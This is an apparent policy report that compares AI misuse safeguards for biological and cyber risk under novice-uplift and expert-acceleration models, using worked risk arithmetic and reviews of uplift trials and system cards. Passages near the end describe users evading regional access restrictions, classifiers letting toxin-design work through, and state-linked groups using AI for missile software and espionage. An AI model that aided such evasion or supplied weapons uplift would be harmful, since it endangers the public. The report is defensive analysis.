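# Ranking AI safeguards when causal models of misuse disagree

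## Why the best safeguard depends on how AI would cause harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The most serious cases are biological, where AI might help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon, and cyber, where it might help someone attack computer systems that a country depends on. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the risk of misuse, and it can be built into the AI system, control access to it, or operate outside it. Governments, AI companies and private funders have limited money, so they have to decide which safeguards to prioritize. Their decision depends on how they think AI would lead to harm, which is disputed even among people who believe the danger is real.

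Take a funder who wants to reduce biological misuse and can afford one of three safeguards, all at the same price.

- Safeguard A is a set of refusals and classifiers on generally available AI models. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they run separate programs (the classifiers) that check questions and answers and block harmful ones.
- Safeguard B is vetted access and monitoring for specialist users. The developer opens its most sensitive biological capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked, and then watches how they use them.
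- Safeguard C is screening of DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, includes measures of all three kinds. The Forum calls measures in or around the AI system "technical" and those in the outside world "societal". According to the brief, filters can block legitimate scientific questions, identity checks create friction and privacy concerns for honest users, and synthesis screening is limited by the quality of its databases and the number of suppliers that take part. The Forum does not rank the measures, because researchers are still working out how to assess their effectiveness.

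Ranking safeguards also requires an account of the misuse pathway, the sequence of steps from a person's intention to the harm. A causal model describes which steps and actors matter on a pathway, how they depend on one another, and where AI and safeguards change them. In the novice-uplift model, AI raises catastrophic risk mainly by giving unskilled people abilities they lacked, while in the expert-acceleration model it does so mainly by making skilled people faster or able to do more harm. The two models differ on whose uplift matters most. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as textbooks, search engines and colleagues.

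The table shows how much harm each safeguard would prevent per year under each model. All the numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

| Safeguard | Harm removed under the novice-uplift model | Harm removed under the expert-acceleration model |
|---|---|---|
| A: classifiers and refusals on general models | 60 | 10 |
| B: vetted access and monitoring for specialists | 10 | 70 |
| C: screening of DNA orders and customers | 45 | 40 |

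The funder should buy A under the novice-uplift model but B under the expert-acceleration model, where A ranks last. The classifiers have the same performance and cost in both cases, but the people they have to stop are different. Controls on the public version of an AI model help a great deal against people who depend on that version, and much less against a specialist who works through other channels.

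A funder who is unsure which causal model is correct can give each one a probability, called its model weight. Here, p is the weight on the novice-uplift model. If the expert-acceleration model is the only other one considered, its weight is 1 − p.

### How a pathway model turns a safeguard into a number

Figures like those in the table have to come from some calculation. Most quantitative work on misuse uses a product of four factors:

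expected harm per year = N × m × S × D

Here N is the number of actors who try, m is the number of attempts each makes per year, S is the probability that every step of an attempt succeeds, and D is the harm from one success. S is the product s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ, where sᵢ is the probability that step i succeeds given that the earlier steps did.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use these four factors for misuse. They separate the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. Better prospects may attract new people, while faster work lets each person try more often. They break down the success probability in the most detail, so that an analyst can find the bottlenecks where a safeguard would have most effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has an equation that multiplies factors in the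 same way for each pathway. It then adds the products, weighting each by how much a given way of releasing the AI system exposes the world to that pathway.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with more detail on safeguards. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.) It estimates risk by multiplying the number of attempts, the damage per success and the average probability of success. That probability rises with the time a person invests, and it is averaged over the amounts of time people are willing to spend. Safeguards on the AI system make each useful answer take more time, which shifts the whole curve of success against time to the right, so fewer people succeed before they give up. The uplift from the AI system is the risk with the safeguarded system in use minus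 the risk with no such system. Clymer and colleagues point out that measures in the outside world affect the estimate differently, by lowering either the harm from a successful attempt or the chance of success itself.

A safeguard's value depends on factors it does not change, as a small example shows. Suppose 200 people each make one attempt a year, and each attempt has three steps with these probabilities of success: planning (0.5), obtaining materials (0.2), and the remaining work (0.1). The chance that all three succeed is 0.01. If each success causes 40 units of harm, expected harm is 200 × 1 × 0.01 × 40, or 80 units a year. Now suppose screening halves the chance of obtaining materials, from 0.2 to 0.1, and changes nothing else.

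| Situation | Harm without screening | Harm with screening | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 actors, 40 units per success | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 actors, 40 units per success | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 actors, 400 units per success | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 actors who can never complete the last step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Screening has the same effect on its own step in every row, but the harm it removes ranges from 0 to 40 units. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, so the absolute reduction depends on how large the total was to begin with. For the same reason, the benefits of safeguards do not simply add up. If another measure has already halved the number of actors in the first row, harm is down to 40 units before screening starts, and screening removes 20 units instead of 40.

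AI can affect any of the four factors, at least in the cyber case, where the data are better. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack and estimated how AI changes each factor. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the main contributor across the nine models. AI also did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. These results are tentative. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine models, language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. But the results suggest that nobody can settle the funder's problem by assuming in advance that one factor, or one class of attacker, matters most.

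### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

An estimate of this kind is subject to both parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the numbers in a given model. In the case above, the chance of obtaining materials might be 0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.2, and expected harm without screening would then be 40 or 160 units instead of 80. Structural uncertainty concerns which causal model is right, that is, which actors, steps and connections belong in it. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues reviewed this problem for health economics in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* and sorted structural uncertainties into four groups, one of which concerns the events that a model includes.

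The structure of the safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on its first supporting claim, that the AI assistant can add to the risk in question only by helping novices along one particular pathway. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Expert judgement of the AI system's test results has to support this claim. The time curves, the number of attempts and the damage estimates all come later. Varying those quantities would not show an analyst how useful vetted access for specialists is as a safeguard, because the calculation has no specialists in it. The paper offers a worked example and describes its uplift model as a toy, but a developer who used the method in practice would need to defend the first claim as carefully as the numbers.

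Analysts usually handle uncertain parameters by simulation. They draw a value for each parameter from its plausible range, calculate the result, repeat this thousands of times with the same equations and report the spread. In *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, Oakley (2009) distinguishes Y, the model's output when its inputs are correct, from Y*, the real quantity. Sampling the inputs measures uncertainty about Y but not about Y*. The difference between Y and Y* is the structural error, which affects every draw but does not show up in the spread.

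Suppose the funder's analyst accepts the novice-uplift model in the invented table and lets each figure in its column vary by 50 per cent in either direction. Safeguard A then ranges from 30 to 90, B from 5 to 15, and C from 22.5 to 67.5. C sometimes beats A, so the simulation shows some doubt about which safeguard ranks first, but B comes last in every run. The analyst could report with complete confidence that B is the worst buy, although it is the best buy by a wide margin under the expert-acceleration model. A model that leaves out skilled actors treats their contribution as certain to be zero, and varying the other figures doesn't change that assumption.

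Published risk models have similar gaps, and careful modellers list them. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues draw parameter values at random and explain that all the randomness in their results reflects uncertainty about parameters. Models like theirs can include a "leak" term for unmodelled routes to the harm, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, though they expect that better odds would attract more actors. That link could make a large difference to a safeguard's value. If screening in the first row of the small case also led half of the 200 actors not to try, harm would fall from 80 to 20, and screening would prevent 60 units of harm instead of 40.

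Statisticians have long known that ignoring uncertainty about a model's structure makes people overconfident. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, splits a model into structural assumptions and parameters whose meaning depends on those assumptions. He objects to the common habit of picking the single best structure and then treating it as certainly correct. In one of his examples, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts used ten econometric models in 1980 to forecast the price of oil. Under the group's main scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39, and the spread among the models implied a 90 per cent range of about $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper attributes the miss only partly to the structure of the models. The range also left out the forecasting error within each model and the group's eleven other scenarios, one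 of which resembled what happened. Still, the funder risks the same kind of mistake. The forecasters had several models and a range that looked wide, but the range depended on a main scenario that they had stopped questioning.

Data can sometimes expose a bad model structure, since a model that cannot fit the record under any reasonable parameter values is probably wrong. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the structure is right. In *Complexity in Mathematical Models of Public Health Policies*, Basu and Andrews (2013) stress that many models can fit the same data, and they illustrate the consequences with a simplified HIV example. Suppose the only known fact is that a typical patient infects six other people during the early phase of infection. That could mean six infections a month for one month, or two a month for three months. Treatment that starts after one month prevents none of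 these infections in the first case and four in the second. The two cases differ only in the numbers used in one model, but models with different structures can also imply the same total and completely different effects for an intervention. Biological misuse is especially prone to this problem. The lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the total risk, as Murray and colleagues observe, but many combinations of actors, skills and steps are consistent with that bound.

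According to the glossary *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, the direct way to examine structural uncertainty is to compare the results of models with different structures. For the funder, that means using both columns of the table, and there are three main methods for reaching a decision from them. With separate rankings, the analyst ranks the safeguards under each causal model and leaves the rankings uncombined. With Bayesian model averaging, the analyst multiplies each model's estimate of a safeguard's effect by that model's weight and adds the results to produce a single ranking. With robustness across models, the analyst looks for a safeguard that meets a criterion for acceptable performance, stated in advance, under every model.

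## The novice-uplift model

The first column of the funder's table is based on the novice-uplift model. The argument for this model starts from the fact that biological attacks are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to commit one rarely have the expertise and resources to succeed, and that widespread access to AI could make up for some of what they lack. The article quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who worries that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

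As a causal claim, the model has four premises:

1. Some people would try to cause mass harm but lack the skill.
2. Skill is the binding constraint on them, so they would get much further if they had it and nothing else changed.
3. AI supplies the missing skill, beyond what the internet and other resources already supply.
4. The number of people able to carry out an attack therefore rises, and attacks become more likely.

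The model needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### From an evaluation result to a risk estimate

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts numbers on every premise for one scenario. An individual, or a group of at most five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, releases a virus and causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimate multiplies six factors:

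- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti connects this product to tests of AI systems by imagining a test result and asking which factors it would change. In the main scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus of moderate complexity within three months, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti does not claim that any AI system has reached this threshold. The table gives the central values before and after the threshold. The last column multiplies them,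 using Righetti's 20 per cent chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Attempts per million capable people per year | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
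| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |

(Righetti's tables label the operational figures as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses them as success rates.)

The last column adds up to 0.16 per cent before and 1.14 per cent after. Righetti's totals, which come from simulations over the full range of each factor, are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 1,000 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the estimate and gave their own. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their rough agreement is not independent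 confirmation. The median expert also expected AI to have a smaller effect on skill, with the number of capable people growing from 75,000 to 350,000.

In the table, novices are a small part of the risk before the threshold. Biologists with PhDs account for about three quarters of the chance of an epidemic before it and about a fifth after it. On these numbers, the novice-uplift model describes a change that capable AI would cause, and it would poorly describe a world without such AI. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. The estimate leaves out well-resourced groups, so it can't show that novices matter more than those groups.

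Much of the increase depends on Righetti's assumption that people without PhDs would try twice as often once they knew that AI improved their chances. Without that doubling, the total would reach about 0.69 per cent instead of 1.14. The model multiplies attempt rates by success rates, so raising both has a much larger effect than raising either alone. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when Righetti raises only the laboratory success rate of science graduates to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 when only their attempt rate rises to one per million. Making both changes pushes the figure above 100,000.

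The same arithmetic explains why safeguard A scores so well in the first column of the funder's table. After the threshold, if A worked perfectly, it would cancel the effect of AI on everyone without a PhD and lower the annual chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. If B worked perfectly, it would cancel the effect on PhD biologists and lower the chance by 0.12 points. If C halved operational success in all three groups, it would lower the chance by 0.57 points. Real safeguards would achieve less, and A would lose its lead over C if it stopped fewer than about two thirds of the cases it targets.

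### Motive, skill and patience

Righetti rates the evidence as weak for three of the six factors: laboratory success, the rate of attempts, and the chance of an epidemic. The premise about motive depends on the rate of attempts, which public records measure poorly because they miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Some specialists told Righetti that the true rate for one kind of plot was more than 30 times the official one. Motive may also depend on skill. Righetti gives PhD biologists a rate of attempts ten times that of science graduates, reasoning that they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. If so, the group with motive but no skill is smaller than a simple count of unskilled people would suggest.

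The case for skill as the binding constraint is better. Technical difficulty is the most common explanation in the literature for why epidemic terrorism has not happened, and many of Righetti's interviewees thought the laboratory work much harder than the practical obstacles around it. Some thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses. Many also described several imperfect layers of defence rather than a single step that stops everyone. Removing one layer raises the risk by less when the remaining layers are strong.

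Patience is another constraint. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to work on an attack for a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In a survey of experts and superforecasters, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of laboratory success after three months and 7 per cent after twelve. Most of the expected successes therefore come from unusually persistent people. AI would add many capable actors only if it helped novices succeed within the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

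Respondents split into two camps on whether a known virus design could cause an epidemic. Righetti applies one value to every group, so in this calculation the dispute changes the total risk but not each group's share of it. The reviewers thought the value should differ between groups.

### What novices can do with AI

Two studies from February 2026 test whether AI supplies the missing skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half had only the internet. The other half also had the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots,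 of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of 77 participants with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

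The trial had nine completions in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore chose to pool all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a modest loss, but makes a very large gain unlikely. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

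Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors, set the threshold in the GovAI report at a rise of 10 percentage points in a similar kind of study. The observed difference was a fall of 1.4 points. The trial does not quite exclude the threshold, because at the top of the confidence interval for the core sequence, completion would rise from 6.6 to about 17 per cent. The trial's tasks were also easier than the one in the threshold, because participants did the steps separately, some in simplified form, instead of carrying out one procedure from start to finish.

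*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based work. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. The ten without a science background alternated between the two conditions from task to task, while the other 47 each stayed in one. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, and AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The abstract's phrase "4.16 times more accurate" overstates this gain because 4.16 is an odds ratio.

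Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The comparison favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It also covers only written answers, which are a small part of expertise.

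Zhang and colleagues found no gain from AI on one long virology problem, for which participants received the key scientific paper. Those with only the internet scored 0.58, and those with AI scored 0.53. This is probably because AI helps novices mostly by finding and assembling information, so the advantage disappears once they have the right source. The result is less reliable because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

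The study also gives reason to doubt that safeguard A, the controls on general models, comes close to the perfect version in the calculation above. Of the participants with AI, 89.6 per cent gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, although they were answering test questions rather than planning an attack.

These two results are compatible. Both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both gave the comparison group internet access. But the studies defined success differently. In the computer-based study, a novice received a question that experts had already put into technical language, and a correct answer was enough. In the laboratory, the novice had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the reply and carry it out by hand. One mistake in a sequence could undo earlier progress. Hong and colleagues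 suggest that experts can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, which novices often cannot do. In their study, participants who used AI more did not do better, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still draws on these two studies for its evidence about novices, which suggests that comparable trials with 2026 models are scarce or unpublished.

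### Tacit skill and long chains of steps

The main objection to the novice-uplift model is that information was never the main obstacle. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera points out that published instructions have existed for decades. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, failure and experienced supervision, as in plumbing or surgery. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. If such skill is the constraint, a system that produces text will help only a little.

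Righetti reports several replies to the objection. Many of the classic examples of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and techniques have become simpler since then. People also vary, so a few may learn very fast even if the average learner is slow. The laboratory trial gives these replies some further support. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on manual technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Participants did badly on a task that required them to choose the right design and materials, where the AI models often gave wrong answers. A later analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that incorrect advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

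A related objection is that building a bioweapon takes many steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that if each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1 per cent (0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent). If AI made one step certain, the chance would only double, to about 1.6 per cent. Olvera concludes that help with some steps will leave the overall odds extremely low.

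This shows that a typical novice will probably fail, but the novice-uplift model doesn't depend on a typical novice succeeding, because many attempts can add up to a large risk even if each has little chance. Modest help at every step can also compound into a large effect. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing them all would rise about tenfold, to 8 per cent. The trial shows little sign of this compounding so far. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely, but Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.3 for the core sequence, with a wide interval.

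In theory, repeated attempts weaken the objection further. Someone who could try each of the seven steps up to three times would have an 87.5 per cent chance at each and a 39 per cent chance overall. This assumes that people notice their failures, have the means to start again, and have the same chance every time. A person who lacks the necessary skill may fail for the same reason on every attempt, and someone who is arrested cannot try again. Participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts within the eight weeks, and about 6 per cent finished the core sequence.

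Multiplying average success rates also ignores differences between people. Suppose one novice in ten has a 90 per cent chance of success at every step, and the others have about 46 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent per step, but about 5 per cent of the whole group would complete all seven steps, more than six times the result of multiplying the averages. Righetti makes a similar correction and assumes that people who succeed in the laboratory are also more capable than average at the operational steps.

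The remaining reply is that AI models improve. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models in May 2026 scored 55 to 61 per cent on the virology troubleshooting test without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. That is about twice what novices using AI scored in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. A better model does not automatically make its user better, however, since models working alone already outperformed the novices they were helping on many of the tests. How much better models help in the laboratory will depend on why participants failed in 2025. If wrong advice held them back, more accurate models should help considerably, and a repeat of the trial would show improvement in the tasks that depend on design and choice of materials. If they failed for lack of practice, better answers would make less difference until AI could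 also watch them work and correct their technique.

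## The expert-acceleration model

The second column of the funder's table is about people who already have the practice that novices lack, such as working virologists and experienced hackers. In the expert-acceleration model, a small number of these people, or organisations that employ them, could already attempt a catastrophic attack. Time, labour and the state of design knowledge limit what they can do. AI relaxes these limits, so their attacks become more frequent, more likely to work or more destructive. On this model, AI also adds more harm through skilled people than through novices. Evidence that AI helps experts supports only part of the model, because it doesn't show which group's added harm is greater.

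### What acceleration changes in the formula

People who say that AI "accelerates" experts may mean that experts work faster, succeed more often, or do more harm with each success. Each effect changes a different factor in the product N × m × S × D. The table applies invented doublings to a case from the first section, in which 20 skilled actors each make one attempt a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success and 400 units of harm per success.

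| Effect of AI | Factor | Change | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80 |
| Faster work | m | 1 → 2 attempts a year | 160 |
| Higher chance of success | S | 1% → 2% | 160 |
| Greater harm per success | D | 400 → 800 units | 160 |
| All three | m, S and D | as above | 640 |

Suppose safeguard B, vetted access for specialists, fully cancels the effect of AI, while safeguard C, DNA screening, halves the chance of obtaining materials. If AI has only one of the three effects, B and C tie, because each removes 80 units. If it has all three, B removes 560 units and C removes 320. In general, if AI multiplies the harm from skilled actors by k, B removes 80(k − 1) units and C removes 40k, so B removes more only when k is above 2. The funder therefore needs to know how much AI helps experts as well as whether it helps them.

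Faster work raises m only if the actors use the time they save to try again. A group that plans a single attack will carry it out sooner, but not more often. Speed can still help such a group by leaving less time for things to go wrong. Suppose a project takes four years, and each year there is a one-in-four chance that arrests, lost funding or quarrels end it. It has a 32 per cent chance of reaching the end. If AI cuts the project to two years, the chance rises to 56 per cent. The extra speed raises S but does not change m.

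Saving labour can also raise N if N counts teams. If AI does the work of three members of each five-person team, twenty specialists can form ten teams instead of four. D rises if AI helps experts design something more harmful than what already exists. New designs would also weaken safeguards built around known threats, including the sequence databases that C depends on.

### Tests of experts with AI

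In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's account of how it tested an AI model) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success, although it could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. This conclusion closely matches the expert-acceleration model and covers two of its three effects. However, the tests behind it were small and mostly lacked a comparison group.

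Anthropic considered one exercise the strongest sign that AI might substitute for scarce specialists. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a person skilled in using LLMs, and each pair had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the pairs planned about 36 times as fast if the graders were right. No pair did the same work without AI to check the graders' estimate.

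Planning is also only part of a project. If a fraction f of the work goes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the project goes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. With k at 36 and planning at a fifth of the work, the project goes 1.24 times as fast. Even if planning were half the work, it would go only 1.95 times as fast. Safeguard B needs a doubling to beat C, so neither speedup is enough unless AI also raises the chance of success or the harm.

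Three of the six pairs included a plant disease specialist, and the other three included a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs, which suggested to Anthropic that the AI model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. Six pairs are too few to establish this, and nobody measured how large the difference in performance would have been without AI.

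In the card's closest equivalent to a controlled trial, ten PhD chemists worked independently on a scenario about new chemical weapons. Seven had the AI model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant gain over the internet-only group, but a comparison with three people is weak evidence. In another exercise, five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

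The reviewers' criticisms matter most for S. They found that Mythos 5 preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that its first plans were too optimistic. It also made occasional errors that would ruin a project if nobody caught them. A team could therefore plan much faster without becoming much more likely to succeed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the tests on a later model, objects that those tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. ("CB" stands for chemical and biological.) A panel that small could just as easily miss real uplift as exaggerate it.

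The evidence on design comes from harmless tasks. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a problem that Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people from the top of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. The task was to study measurements of some RNA sequences, predict how others would score, and design better ones. On average, the model scored higher than three quarters of the people on design and 90 per cent on prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. A large gain on this task would not necessarily mean a larger D, because a weapon has to work in the world as well as score well on one measured property.

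### Automated laboratory work

If planning takes almost no effort, laboratory work sets the pace, and AI can speed up some of that too. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a standard test protein more cheaply. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six months and six rounds, the system tested 29,527 different recipes. (OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* gives a figure of more than 36,000.) The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published method, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

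People mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials while the experiments ran. Between rounds, they bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, improved two of the main components themselves, and gave GPT-5 the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the round after the last two changes. Smith and colleagues did not run the same robots with human scientists or a conventional optimisation program choosing the recipes, so nobody can say how much of the 40 per cent saving came from GPT-5.

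This kind of automation raises the chance of success at a single step by letting a team test more designs. If one design in a thousand works, a team that can test 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one that does, and a team that can test 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The gain depends on a quick and cheap way to measure success, which the protein recipes had and many parts of a weapons project would lack. It also depends on access to the robots. The laboratory's software checked that each experiment was scientifically valid and physically possible. A commercial laboratory could also check customers and their purposes at that point, much as safeguard C does for DNA orders.

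### What working scientists did with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. They were in regions where the company does not offer its service, and they or their suppliers had evaded that restriction.

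- In one case, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and a military institute was to host it. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research outputs.
- Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how a virus with pandemic potential adapts to mammals. Classifiers confined this person to Anthropic's weakest AI models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical.
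- A third user had the more capable Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics.
- The last two cases concerned the design or redesign of toxins, largely with medical aims, in state-supported research. Claude's classifier let most of this work through.

The cases confirm that skilled people in state-linked research want these AI models and go to some trouble to get them, but they are much weaker evidence that the models speed up their work. One scientist finished a grant application in an hour, but nobody recorded how long it would have taken otherwise, and writing an application is a small part of a research project. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most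 were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for both medical and harmful use. Because this review looked at state research institutions, it would have found scientists whether or not novices were misusing AI elsewhere.

The cases provide more evidence about how safeguards work on experts. Safeguard A, the classifiers on general models, had some effect on skilled users when the work resembled known threats. It had little effect on the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep known weapons out of novices' reach. The company concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, which is an argument for safeguard B. But a vetting programme that only confirmed identity and qualifications might have admitted these users, who were real scientists, some backed by credible institutions.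 B would also have to assess institutions and purposes.

Hostile purposes are clearer outside biology. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write missile guidance software. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. In a cyber case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI to automate much of its operation, from developing tools to extracting stolen data. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated processes. Both groups already had skills, and AI gave them more labour. Anthropic also describes individuals whose campaigns against many victims would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The cyber cases therefore give some support to both causal models.

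### Whether experts would attack, and whether they would need AI

The expert-acceleration model depends on people who have both skill and a wish to cause mass harm, and there seem to be very few of them. Righetti's central estimates for biologists with PhDs imply that, without help from AI, a capable lone biologist would attack about once every 170 years. If AI made attacks ten times as frequent, they would still be about 17 years apart, and only one release in five would start an epidemic. When there are so few attackers, multiplying their number creates a large risk only if each attack does enormous harm.

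This objection is weaker for organisations, where the people with the motive and the people with the skill can be different. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Only the leadership needed a hostile purpose. Such a programme counts as one actor in N, but it has the labour of thousands and could cause far more harm than an individual. An analyst would still need to estimate the chance that a state uses a weapon once it has one, which may be low if the state fears retaliation.

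Non-state groups have recruited scientists too. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online research page, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists with PhDs and a $1 billion budget, yet its biological attacks failed. This contradicts the claim that trained people never join such groups, but it also shows that scientific training and money were not enough. It is unclear what else the cult needed. If it lacked specialist knowledge in the right field, a system like Mythos 5 might have supplied it, but AI would have made less difference if the cult lacked careful management or practical skill.

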